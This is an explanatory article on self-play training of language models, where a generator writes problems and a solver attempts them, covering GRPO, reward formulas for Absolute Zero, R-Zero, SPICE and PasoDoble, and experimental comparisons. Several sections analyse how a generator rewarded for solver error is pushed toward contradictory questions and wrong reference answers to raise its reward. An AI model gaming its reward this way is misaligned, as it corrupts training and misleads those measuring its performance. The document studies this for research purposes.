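# Self-play problem generation for language models: rewarding a generator for a solver's errors

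## How a problem generator and a solver train together

Self-play problem generation trains a language model on problems that a language model wrote. A generator writes the problems, a solver attempts them, and the generator earns reward when the solver does badly. The generator and solver can be separate models or two roles of a single model. Researchers also call the generator a proposer, challenger, conjecturer, questioner or teacher. Most experiments date from 2025 and 2026 and concern mathematics, computer code or formal proof, where a program can often check whether an answer is right.

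A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. It produces an answer by sampling from those probabilities one piece at a time, and sampling again usually produces a different answer. The model's behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, a procedure scores it with a number called the reward, and an update to the weights makes high-scoring outputs more probable.

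For reasoning problems, the solver usually makes several independent attempts, called rollouts, at the same problem. A checker, a program such as a code executor or a proof checker, marks each rollout right or wrong, sometimes by comparing it with a stored reference answer. The solve rate, $s$, is the share of $k$ rollouts marked right. It estimates $p$, the underlying probability that the solver gets the problem right, but the estimate is poor when $k$ is small. For example, if $p = 0.1$, about 43% of groups of eight rollouts have $s = 0$.

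### From marked attempts to an update

A bare reward is hard to interpret, since a correct answer to an easy problem means less than a correct answer to a hard one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, deals with this by comparing each rollout only with the other rollouts on the same problem. If the rewards in a group are $r_1, \dots, r_k$, rollout $i$ receives the advantage

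$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_k)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_k)}.$$

The update raises the probability of every token in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in rollouts with a negative one. Earlier methods used a second network, often as large as the model itself, to predict the expected reward. The group mean replaces that network but requires more sampling, and the DeepSeekMath team drew 64 answers per question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that large groups matter because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group.

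With rewards of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the mean reward is the fraction of correct rollouts, $s$, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{s(1-s)}$. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct rollout an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-s)/s}$ and each wrong one $-\sqrt{s/(1-s)}$. If two of eight rollouts succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so a rare success has a large effect on the weight update.

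If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the solver learns nothing from the problem. The standard deviation is also zero, which is why *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) includes a small constant in the formula's denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

### Why generate problems at all

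As a solver improves on a fixed set of problems, it answers more of them correctly on every attempt. Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University observed this in *DAPO* (2025), a modified form of GRPO. They kept sampling until the batch held only problems with both correct and incorrect answers. This step, the last of several changes added one after another, raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score from 42 to 50 on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition.

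This kind of filtering takes many attempts when the solver almost always succeeds or almost always fails. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number of attempts needed to get at least one success and one failure on a problem as $1/(p(1-p)) - 1$, where $p$ is the solver's success rate. That is 3 attempts at $p = 0.5$, about 10 at $p = 0.9$ and about 100 at $p = 0.99$. The formula is symmetric, so a problem the solver gets right 1% of the time also takes about 100 attempts.

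A filter also cannot add new problems to the set. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) took a small reasoning model that had already trained for more than 20,000 GPU hours, until its gains levelled off. Continuing on the original data added 0.49 points on average over six benchmarks, while switching to fresh problems that tracked the model's level added 3.37 points with less than a third of the compute. Buying more human-style data is possible but expensive. According to Zeng and colleagues, one set of about 103,000 mathematics problems took roughly $138,000 and 127,000 GPU hours to build. Training without reference answers saves only part of this. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) point out that such methods still need well-formed questions, so the labour shifts to writing them.

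RLVE generated fresh problems using 400 hand-written programs. Each program produces one type of problem and has a difficulty setting. A sorting program, for instance, moves on to longer arrays once the solver reaches 90% accuracy at its current level. The programs can produce endless problems and the marking is reliable, but the solver trains on only those 400 types. Replacing the programs with a language model removes that limit, but also removes the guarantee that every problem is sound.

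Some evidence suggests that a good generator could help even with problems far out of the solver's reach. In *MagicBeanStalk* (2026), researchers took 98 hard mathematics problems on which a model had scored zero and added an easier subproblem to each prompt. The subproblem required a capability used in a verified solution to the original. The model then solved 78 of the 98 problems at least once, and its mean accuracy rose to 46.9%. The model was not trained on the subproblems, so the result shows only that helpful easier problems exist.

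### One cycle of Absolute Zero

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses no curated problems. One model plays both generator and solver. Each problem is a triplet of a short Python program, an input, and the output the program returns on that input, with one of the three hidden.

| Task type | The solver sees | The solver supplies | The checker accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | program and input | the output | a value equal to the true output |
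| Abduction | program and output | an input | any input that produces the given output |
| Induction | half of a set of input–output pairs, plus a short description | a program | a program that is right on all the pairs, hidden ones included |

Suppose a program reverses a list and then drops repeated items. Given the input [3, 1, 3], it outputs [3, 1]. In a deduction problem, the solver must find that output. In an abduction problem, the solver sees [3, 1] and must find an input that produces it. The checker would accept [1, 3] as well as the original input.

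Each cycle begins with the model acting as the generator. Its prompt names a task type. For deduction and abduction, the prompt also includes a few earlier triplets from a growing store and an instruction to write something different. The model then writes a program and an input. For induction, the model instead receives a program already in the store and writes new inputs and a description for it.

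Next a Python executor runs the program on the input. The system discards the proposal if the program crashes, returns nothing, uses a package on a list of risky ones, or gives different outputs on two runs. Using only two runs limits computation, but a program whose output varies only occasionally could pass this check. If the proposal survives, the executor's output completes the triplet. The answer to a deduction problem therefore comes from Python rather than the generator, which removes one obvious source of grading errors.

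The same model then attempts the problem as the solver, and the executor grades its answer. The system calculates the solve rate from several rollouts per problem. When a batch has too few valid new problems, the system fills the rest with stored problems.

The solver then receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, a penalty for a wrong answer, and a larger penalty for broken formatting. The generator's reward rises as the solve rate falls, but it is zero when every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails. A single update to the shared weights trains both roles on all three task types, and then the next cycle begins. Whether the generator needs to be trained too is an open question.

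In Absolute Zero, Zhao and colleagues use an update rule similar to GRPO's, but they compare each reward with the average for its role and task type (six averages in all) instead of the average for the individual problem. A problem that the solver always fails gives no signal under GRPO, but it still produces an update in Absolute Zero because its rewards are below the average for its type. This update only makes the sampled wrong answers less likely and contains no example of a right one, so the claim that unsolved problems carry no signal is still approximately true for Absolute Zero.

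The researchers started the process with one triplet, built on a function that returns its input, and they report that the model could have started without it. The model then generated an initial store of triplets before any of its weights changed.

### What the training achieved

The main experiments started from two open Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-7B and its code-specialised version, and tested the trained models on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks. None of the benchmarks closely resembled the training problems, and the system never trained on mathematics as such. The baselines below are models that other groups trained with reinforcement learning on curated problems.

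| Starting model | Further training | Curated problems | Code | Maths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | – | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Absolute Zero | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SimpleRL-Zoo | 8,500 | 54.0 | 38.5 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | none | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
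| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | AceCoder-Rule | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |

Absolute Zero's headline result is 50.4, which is 1.8 points above the best earlier result of 48.6, but the two models had different starting points. When Absolute Zero starts from the plain Qwen2.5-7B, it scores 1.8 points lower than Open-Reasoner-Zero. When it starts from the coder model, it scores well above the table's only baseline for that model, mostly because that baseline trained on code and gained little in mathematics. "Zero data" means only that the process used no curated problems, since both starting models had already learned from enormous amounts of human text and code.

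Training on Python puzzles raised mathematics scores by a striking 10.9 points for one starting model and 15.2 for the other. It is hard to tell how much of this gain is new ability. Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B scores 37.0 in mathematics and 46.7 overall on the same tests, almost exactly the same as Absolute Zero. A raw model may be able to solve a problem but fail to lay out its answer properly, and many kinds of further training would fix that.

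Chen and colleagues ran a control that rewarded only correct formatting, in a smaller system that used the majority answer among the rollouts instead of a checker. Self-play raised a 3-billion-parameter model from 44% to 60% on linear equations, but the format reward alone raised it to about 55%. Formatting accounted for less of the gain on three-digit multiplication, where the model started at 79% and reached 83% with the format reward and 95% with self-play. The model had already been instruction-tuned, so these proportions may not carry over to the raw Qwen models, but the linear-equation result is a reason not to read every gain as better reasoning.

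Larger coder models gained more, with overall improvements of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker starting model, rose from 16.0 to 19.2, compared with 20.5 for SimpleRL-Zoo's training on curated problems. Reported gains on newer models are smaller, though the benchmarks differ, so the gains are not directly comparable. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces figures from another group in which Absolute Zero raises Qwen3-4B-Base from 41.9 to 46.9 and Qwen3-8B-Base from 49.9 to 52.8, averaged over nine benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning. Yu and colleagues add that methods of this family often plateau quickly and sometimes get worse with further training.

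### Where the idea came from, and how it differs from chess

The arrangement is older than its use with language models. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, gave one simulated agent two separate controllers, Alice and Bob. Alice acts first, walking through a maze and flipping a light switch, say, and then stops. Bob must undo what she did or, in environments that can be reset, repeat it. If Alice takes time $t_A$ and Bob takes $t_B$, their rewards are

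$$R_A = \gamma \max(0,\ t_B - t_A), \qquad R_B = -\gamma\, t_B,$$

where $\gamma$ is a scaling constant. Alice profits when Bob is slow but pays for her own time. When Bob fails outright, the rules set $t_B$ to whatever remained of the episode, $t_{\max} - t_A$, so Alice's reward becomes $\gamma \max(0,\ t_{\max} - 2t_A)$. The best-paying tasks are then the quickest ones that defeat Bob, which tend to lie just beyond what he can do.

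Held and colleagues argued that the scheme was inherently unstable. Sukhbaatar and colleagues replied that this argument assumed a sudden jump in Bob's ability, which they thought unlikely in practice.

In *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), Florensa, Held and colleagues addressed the same need without rewarding failure. Each goal was a position for a simulated four-legged robot to reach. After each round, they labelled the goals that the robot had reached between 10% and 90% of the time and trained a generator to produce more like them. Any lower limit under 25% and any upper limit over 75% gave essentially the same result.

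In both cases the environment kept the task-setter from learning to set impossible tasks. Alice set each task by doing it herself, so in a resettable environment Bob's task was always possible. A position that the robot could never reach had a success rate of zero and fell outside the band.

Board games are stricter still, because however the opponent plays, the game can reach only legal positions, and the rules settle who won. Every position is therefore a legitimate test, and a loss always means that someone could have played better or that the position was already lost. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that started with only the rules and reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours by playing itself.

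A problem generator has no fixed rules to work under, because it also writes the test. In Absolute Zero, a code executor partly makes up for this, since a deterministic program that runs has a definite output. A mathematics question in ordinary prose has no executor to check it. If the question contradicts itself, the solver may fail for that reason alone, and a generator rewarded for the solver's failures can then be rewarded for writing a flawed question.

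## Turning solver error into a reward

The most direct way to reward a generator for the solver's errors is to set its reward to $1 - s$, the share of the solver's rollouts that fail. If the solver fails six times out of eight, the reward is 0.75. The reward reaches its maximum of 1 when every rollout fails. This can happen with a hard, sound problem, but also with one that nobody could get right because its conditions are contradictory or its reference answer is wrong. These flawed problems take far less skill to write, so reinforcement learning is likely to push the generator toward them.

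Sound problems with $s = 0$ are not much use either, because GRPO makes no update on them. The generator would earn the most for problems from which the solver learns nothing, so researchers have changed the formula while keeping the solve rate as the input. A reward that depends only on the solve rate is called a difficulty reward.

### The main formulas

Zhao and colleagues made the smallest change. In Absolute Zero, the generator earns

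$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1, \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The formula gives its highest value to the lowest solve rate above zero, although it is described as a reward for moderate difficulty. One success in eight attempts earns 0.875, while four earn only 0.5. The reward rises as problems get harder, then falls to zero when every attempt fails. A proposal that breaks the format or fails the executor's checks earns −1, which is still worse than the zero for an unsolved problem.

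Chen and colleagues use an all-or-nothing version. The solver makes four attempts, and the generator earns 1 if some but not all of them agree on an answer. If all four agree, the problem counts as too easy, and if all four differ, too hard. For coding problems, the generator also writes five unit tests, and it earns 1 if the solver's program passes some but not all of them. This measures how close one program comes to passing rather than how often the solver succeeds. A correct program that fails one faulty test would still earn the generator 1.

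The highest reward sits at a solve rate of one half in the formula that Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, chose:

$$r = 1 - 2\left|s - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|.$$

R-Zero trains the generator and solver as separate models that start from the same weights. The solver attempts each mathematics question ten times, and $s$ is the share of its answers that match the most common one. At least one answer always matches, so $s$ cannot fall below 0.1, and the generator still receives a reward of 0.2 for a question that gets ten different answers.

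Under any of these rules, a generator could keep earning reward by rewriting one well-chosen problem. Huang and colleagues therefore subtract a repetition penalty. They group the questions in a batch by shared wording, then reduce each question's reward by its group's fraction of the batch. If a quarter of the batch consists of near-copies, each copy loses 0.25. When they removed the penalty for Qwen3-4B-Base, the average score fell from 48.1 to 45.8 in mathematics and from 30.4 to 27.6 in general reasoning.

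A smoother curve with the same peak comes from Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*. Their generator reads a document and writes a question whose answer is in the text, and the solver must answer without seeing the document. The reward depends on the variance of the solver's eight marks, which is $s(1-s)$:

$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{(s(1-s) - 0.25)^2}{0.02}\right).$$

An invalid question gets a reward of −0.1. Four months later, *WIST* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same curve with an adjustable width for questions based on web pages.

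The table compares the formulas at five solve rates, without format and repetition penalties. The R-Zero row applies its formula to an ordinary solve rate, which can be zero.

| Generator reward | $s=0$ | $s=1/8$ | $s=1/2$ | $s=7/8$ | $s=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error, $1-s$ | 1 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Absolute Zero | 0 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
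| SPICE | 0.04 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

Absolute Zero's reward differs from raw error in only one cell. The three corrected rewards differ most at one success in eight, where Absolute Zero gives its maximum and R-Zero gives a quarter of its own. R-Zero and SPICE also differ near the middle: at three successes in eight, R-Zero's reward is 0.75 and SPICE's is 0.99. SPICE's reward is therefore nearly flat between solve rates of 3/8 and 5/8, which is sensible when eight attempts are too few to distinguish those rates reliably.

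### Why medium difficulty should help

The usual argument for a solve rate of one half starts from the variance of a right-or-wrong mark. Let the mark $r$ be 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Since $r^2 = r$, the average of $r^2$ is also $p$, and the variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(r) = p - p^2 = p(1-p).$$

The variance is zero when the solver always succeeds or always fails, and it reaches its maximum of 0.25 at $p = 1/2$.

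This matters because GRPO learns from differences between the marks in a group. The absolute values of the advantages given earlier sum to $2k\sqrt{s(1-s)}$ over all $k$ rollouts. This sum roughly measures how much training on the problem changes the solver's weights. For eight rollouts, it is 8 when half succeed, about 5.3 when one succeeds, and 0 when none do.

By this measure, GRPO favours medium difficulty only mildly, since a problem solved once in eight attempts still gets two-thirds of the maximum total. The preference is stronger in SPICE and WIST, because both use a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean but does not divide by its standard deviation. The total is then $2k\,s(1-s)$, which for $k = 8$ is 4 at a success rate of one half and 1.75 at one in eight.

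Avoiding entirely wasted groups is even less of a reason to aim for exactly $p = 0.5$. A group is wasted when all $k$ marks are identical, which happens with probability $p^k + (1-p)^k$. With eight rollouts, that is under 1% at $p = 0.5$ and about 6% at $p = 0.3$, but 43% at $p = 0.1$ and 85% at $p = 0.02$. A generator can therefore avoid most of this waste by keeping $p$ away from 0 and 1.

A gate can also deal with wasted groups. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) describes a system that admits a generated problem only if the solver gets it right in one to seven of eight attempts. Li and colleagues skip the update for a document when every valid question from it has zero variance. But a gate controls only which problems the solver trains on. Unless the generator's own reward changes, it keeps producing problems that are rejected, and each one takes eight attempts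 to test.

Huang and colleagues support their 50% target with a more formal argument taken from earlier work on training curricula. They use the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to describe the gap between the solver's current behaviour $S$ and the best achievable behaviour $S^*$. They cite the bound

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(S \,\|\, S^*) \;\ge\; \frac{p(1-p)}{2\beta^2},$$

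where $\beta$ controls how much randomness the training encourages. The right-hand side is largest at $p = 1/2$. But this is only a lower limit on the gap, and the gap itself could be largest somewhere else. A problem that the solver gets right 5% of the time has a low limit, yet the solver may have a great deal left to learn from it. The size of the gap also does not determine how much of it one round of training closes.

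The case for a success rate of one half is even weaker in Absolute Zero, which averages by task type, so eight identical marks on a problem can still produce an update. A problem the solver always fails gives it no correct answer to imitate, which is a good reason to exclude $s = 0$ but not to prefer four successes in eight attempts over one.

### The number of attempts changes the target

The formulas use the measured solve rate $s$, but a generator can influence only the underlying probability $p$. With few attempts, $s$ can be far from $p$, and the difference matters under Absolute Zero's rule. The following calculation uses Zhao and colleagues' formula but does not come from any of the papers discussed here.

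Suppose the solver makes $k$ independent attempts at a problem. The average value of $1 - s$ is $1 - p$. Absolute Zero pays the same as raw error except when every attempt fails, where it pays 0 instead of 1. That happens with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the expected reward is

$$E[r] = (1-p) - (1-p)^k.$$

To find the peak, write $q = 1 - p$ and differentiate $q - q^k$. The derivative is zero when $kq^{k-1} = 1$, which gives

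$$p^* = 1 - k^{-1/(k-1)}.$$

With two attempts, the reward is highest at $p = 0.5$. With eight attempts, the peak moves to about 0.26, and with 64 to about 0.06. The table shows how the number of attempts changes the ranking of problems.

| Probability of success, $p$ | Expected reward, 8 attempts | Expected reward, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
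| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With eight attempts per problem, the average reward for a problem the solver gets right half the time is almost four times that for one it gets right 2% of the time. With 64 attempts, the 2% problem has the higher average reward. A researcher who increased the number of attempts to measure the solve rate more accurately would therefore also train the generator to favour much harder problems. If the solver still trained on groups of eight attempts, it would fail all eight about 61% of the time on the problems with the highest average reward under 64 attempts.

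With eight attempts, the solver gets the 2% problem right at least once about 15% of the time. In 93% of those cases it succeeds exactly once, so the generator earns 0.875, the highest reward available. A problem with $p = 0.5$ earns 0.875 only about 3% of the time. Medium problems still earn more on average, but in any single batch, a nearly impossible problem that the solver happened to solve once receives the highest reward, and the update will make similar problems more likely.

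Giving zero reward at $s = 0$ removes the incentive to write problems that the solver never gets right, including flawed ones. But a problem with a wrong reference answer can still earn a reward if the solver occasionally gives that answer by accident. Such a problem has a small but positive $p$, and one accidental match in eight attempts earns the maximum reward.

Replacing the zero with a penalty would help. *CompassPlay* (2026), which reruns Absolute Zero's training, gives a fixed penalty to problems that the solver always or never gets right. With eight attempts, any penalty larger than about 0.15 would make the expected reward negative for a problem with $p = 0.02$.

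The R-Zero and SPICE formulas are symmetric around one half, so their expected reward is highest at $p = 0.5$ regardless of the number of attempts $k$. They also give less reward for nearly impossible problems. With a fixed reference answer and eight attempts, the 2% problem has an expected reward of 0.04 under R-Zero's formula and about 0.10 under SPICE's, compared with 0.73 and 0.91 for a problem at $p = 0.5$.

 

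### Experiments that swap one reward for another

Problems get harder as training with these rewards continues. Liu and colleagues took versions of SPICE's generator from several points in training and tested their questions on one fixed version of the solver. The solver's success rate fell from 55% on the earliest generator's questions to 35% on the latest. When the generator was fixed instead, the success rate rose from 55% to 85% with later solvers. Given one passage about the solar system, the generator at step 50 produced a question about the Moon's diameter, which the passage states. Its question at step 480 was about the distance to an imaginary star, which the solver had to work out from the proportions of an eclipse.

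It is less clear which formula trains the best solver. Liu and colleagues tried four generator rewards in SPICE. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, which scored 35.8 overall before training. The "threshold" reward is 1 unless the solver always succeeds or always fails.

| Generator reward | Maths | General reasoning | Overall, as published | Overall, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | 48.2 | 30.8 | 40.7 | 41.9 |
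| Threshold | 48.6 | 31.6 | 41.4 | 42.4 |
| R-Zero | 50.0 | 33.9 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| SPICE | 50.6 | 35.0 | 44.9 | 44.9 |

The last column recalculates the overall scores because the published figures are slightly inconsistent. SPICE's overall score is the average of eleven benchmarks, seven in mathematics and four in general reasoning. Applying the same weights to the other rows gives higher overall scores than the published ones. The ranking stays the same, but SPICE's lead over Absolute Zero's reward shrinks from 4.2 points to 3.0, and its lead over R-Zero's shrinks from 1.3 to 0.8.

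In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) put R-Zero's reward formula into Absolute Zero, using the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. They expected a target of one half to strengthen the solver's training signal, but final validation accuracy fell by 2%, and the new reward made little difference to how varied the model's outputs were. They concluded that R-Zero's gains must come from other parts of the system.

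One swap is not enough evidence for that conclusion. In both experiments, the reward that did best was the one the system was designed around. Settings such as the learning rate and the mix of problems may suit that reward, which would put any replacement at a disadvantage.

The systems also differ in ways that could make different rewards suitable. SPICE compares rollouts on the same question, so variance in their marks directly affects the solver's update, while Absolute Zero compares each rollout with an average for the whole task type. The reliability of the marks could matter too. Python computes the outputs in Absolute Zero, so a low solve rate usually means that the problem is hard. In SPICE, the generator extracts the answer from a document, and a low solve rate may mean that this answer is wrong. Rewarding one success in eight so highly would then select for bad questions. Neither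 experiment tested these explanations.

### How much a single run can show

Chance could also explain some of the disagreement. Two training runs with identical settings produce different models because they sample different problems and answers. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Chae and colleagues report repeated runs for their reward comparisons.

*CompassPlay* gives some idea of how much scores vary between training runs. It trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with Absolute Zero's reward three times, changing only the random seed, and averaged eleven evaluations from late in each run. The mean score across the runs was 56.9 on coding, with a standard deviation of 0.7, and 47.7 on mathematics, with a standard deviation of 1.1. On MATH500, one of the mathematics benchmarks, the standard deviation was 2.6.

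If two single runs each vary by that much, the difference between them varies by $\sqrt{2}$ times as much, or about 1.0 point on coding and 1.5 on mathematics. Two runs with the same reward could therefore easily differ by 2 points in mathematics. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, and Chae and colleagues used a different validation set, so this does not show that their result was chance. But a drop of 2% in one comparison is weak evidence against a target of one half. SPICE's lead of about one point over R-Zero's formula is also weak evidence for the variance curve, while its lead of three or four points over Absolute Zero's formula is harder to attribute to chance.

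In one CompassPlay run, the generator received no reward, but its problems still changed during training because it shared weights with the solver. That run scored 55.0 on coding and 48.0 on mathematics, so Absolute Zero's difficulty reward added about 1.9 points on coding and nothing on mathematics. If removing the reward has so small an effect, researchers would need many runs to detect the effect of changing its shape.

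Chen and colleagues ran each setting three times, but their best-known comparison uses the format-only control described earlier, which changed the solver's reward rather than the generator's. It therefore cannot show whether an all-or-nothing generator reward is better than a graded one.

In that control, the standard deviation on linear equations was 1.0 point for the full method and 1.5 for the format reward, well below the gap between them. On multiplication, the format reward had a standard deviation of 7.9 points, so one run could have scored close to the untrained model or more than ten points above it. These scores are also the best that each run reached on the test set over 100 steps. Picking the best step raises the scores and hides any later decline, so they are unsuitable for judging whether a reward keeps working.

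Small models are a separate problem, because repeating a run on the same model cannot show whether the result holds for a larger one. A stronger solver might learn from rarer successes, or a stronger generator might find flaws in a reward that a 3-billion-parameter model never finds. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not hold for larger models or other self-play systems. Single runs on small models can reveal large effects, such as a reward that makes training fail outright, but they cannot settle whether the best target solve rate is one half or one quarter.

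Even with better measurement, difficulty rewards can't distinguish between equally hard problems that differ in how much they help the solver. Suppose the solver solves each of two problems half the time, one about reversing strings and the other about modular arithmetic. The arithmetic problem is probably more useful for improving its mathematics, but any reward that depends only on $s$ is the same for both. CompassPlay makes this objection and is among the papers that instead reward the generator for estimated solver progress.

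## Where the correct answer comes from

A reward for low solve rates rewards measured error, which is the share of rollouts that disagree with the reference answer. A rollout may disagree because the solver is wrong, because the reference is wrong and the checker marks a correct rollout as a failure, or because the question has no single answer. For example, "A rectangle has a perimeter of 20. What is its area?" allows any area up to 25. If the reference is 25 because the model that wrote it assumed a square, a solver that assumes sides of 4 and 6 will answer 24 and fail.

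### How wrong references raise the reward

Suppose a solver is right on 90% of problems and, when a reference is wrong, matches it 5% of the time by accident. If a share $e$ of the references is wrong, the average raw-error reward is

$$(1-e)(1-0.90) + e(1-0.05) = 0.10 + 0.85e.$$

When every reference answer is correct, the generator's average reward is 0.10. If half the reference answers become wrong, the average rises to 0.525, even though the problems are no harder and the solver is the same. To get the same reward with correct reference answers, the generator would have to write problems hard enough to cut the solver's accuracy from 90% to 47.5%.

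The gap is wider on a single problem, where the generator earns 0.10 if the reference is correct and 0.95 if it is wrong. Reinforcement learning would therefore push the generator toward wrong references wherever it can influence them. A generator that writes the references can write wrong ones, and any other generator can still choose questions that the source of the references tends to get wrong.

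The corrected rewards weaken this incentive to different degrees. With eight attempts, Absolute Zero's formula gives the problem with the wrong reference an expected reward of 0.29, still almost three times the 0.10 for the problem with the correct reference. R-Zero's formula, applied to a fixed reference, gives the problem with the correct reference the higher reward, 0.20 compared with 0.10. But this works only if the solver rarely gives the same wrong answer as the reference. If the reference contains a common mistake that the solver makes half the time, the problem's expected reward under R-Zero's formula is 0.73, as much as any problem with a correct reference can receive.

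Wrong references also harm the solver. If one rollout in eight matches a wrong reference, GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of 2.65 and the other seven −0.38 each, including any that were right. If each rollout has a 5% chance of matching, at least one of the eight matches on about a third of the problems with wrong references. On the rest, none match and GRPO makes no update.

### Answers computed by a program

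A code executor, such as the one in Absolute Zero, is the most reliable source of reference answers. It works there because the questions are about what a program does, so running the program can check the answer. Running a program does not show whether it meets a written description, so a coding problem in ordinary prose needs tests, and in self-play a model has to write them.

Chen and colleagues had the generator write five tests for each programming problem. They argue that the generator's answers deserve no special trust, because in most self-play systems the generator and solver start from the same model and are equally prone to error. Checking an arithmetic answer takes about as much work as finding it, so there is no gain in having the generator supply one. Testing a program is often easier than writing it, so the generator's tests can be useful even when it could not reliably write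 the program. A 3-billion-parameter coding model trained this way improved from 32.0% to 39.1% on 123 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, which is about nine more problems solved. The generator's tests may still fail a correct program, and all five may miss a bug.

In formal mathematics, a proof checker takes the place of a reference answer. The generator writes a statement in a formal language such as Lean, the solver writes a proof, and the checker verifies every step. A proof that passes is correct. Failure is harder to interpret, because the solver fails every time on a false statement and also on a true statement that is too hard for it. If the reward is the solver's raw error rate, the generator gets the maximum for both. The checker also cannot check whether a formal statement expresses the mathematical question its writer intended.

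### Answers taken from a document

Most questions in ordinary language can't be answered by running a program. In SPICE, the generator instead takes answers from documents that the solver can't see, which Liu and colleagues call an information asymmetry. This addresses Chen and colleagues' objection even though one model plays both roles, because a model is more likely to be right when it can read the answer in a text than when it works from memory.

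A reference answer taken from a document can be wrong because the document is wrong or out of date, or because the generator copied the wrong figure. A question may also make no sense without the document. For example, "How many people took part in the survey?" has a definite answer only for someone who has the report, so a solver without it would fail nearly every time.

Yu and colleagues compare SPICE with R-Zero, which uses no documents and takes its reference answers from the solver. Starting from Qwen3-4B-Base, SPICE averages 51.4 on nine benchmarks and R-Zero averages 48.2. Starting from Qwen3-8B-Base, the averages are 55.4 and 53.7. The SPICE scores come from Liu and colleagues' own report, while Yu and colleagues ran R-Zero themselves, so differences in setup could account for some of the gap. Documents supply new facts and topics as well as reliable answers, and this comparison cannot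 separate the two benefits.

WIST replaces the fixed collection with the open web. It builds a tree of topics within a subject, then retrieves and cleans web pages for each branch. Li and colleagues report that it improved all four starting models and usually beat both self-play without documents and self-play on a fixed collection. Web pages make it easier to cover a particular subject, but the answers depend on how well the cleaning step removes unreliable text.

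### Answers written by the generator

*Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes PasoDoble, which checks the solver's answers against the generator's own. The generator and solver are separate models that start from the same weights, and both first train on examples of the required format. The generator then reads a passage of mathematical text and writes a question with an answer. The solver tries to answer the question several times without seeing the passage.

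PasoDoble is riskier than SPICE because the passage need not contain the answer. For instance, when a passage only states a theorem, the generator has to invent a problem and solve it correctly. From step 40 onward, the generator copied roughly 40–50% of its questions from the passage, combined the passage with its own knowledge for another 40–50%, and relied on its own knowledge alone for the remaining 4–10%.

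Zhang and colleagues expected the generator to exploit its reward by writing wrong answers. The reward rises as the solve rate (the share of the solver's attempts that match the generator's answer) falls, but it is zero when the solve rate is 20% or lower. The generator also gets no reward for a question too similar to its recent ones. The solver trains only on questions with a solve rate above 20% and below 100%.

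The researchers tested the generator's reference answers by sampling 100 question–answer pairs from each of several checkpoints of a 1.7-billion-parameter model and comparing the answers with those of GPT-5 Mini, a stronger OpenAI model.

| Solve rate | Generator's answers that matched GPT-5 Mini's |
|---|---|
| 100% | 90.2% |
| above 20%, below 100% | 73.0% |
| 20% or below | 30.7% |

In the bottom row, where the solver almost always failed, about 69% of the reference answers were wrong when checked against GPT-5 Mini. A generator rewarded for raw solver error would therefore have earned most of its highest rewards on problems with wrong reference answers. The true share of wrong references may be somewhat lower, because GPT-5 Mini also makes mistakes, probably more of them on hard questions. Even in the middle row, which supplies the solver's training data, more than a quarter of the references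 disagreed with GPT-5 Mini.

The references improved during training, from 50% agreement with GPT-5 Mini at the start to 58.7% at step 200. This may be because the generator gets no reward unless the solver sometimes matches the reference, and two models are more likely to agree on a correct answer than on a particular wrong one.

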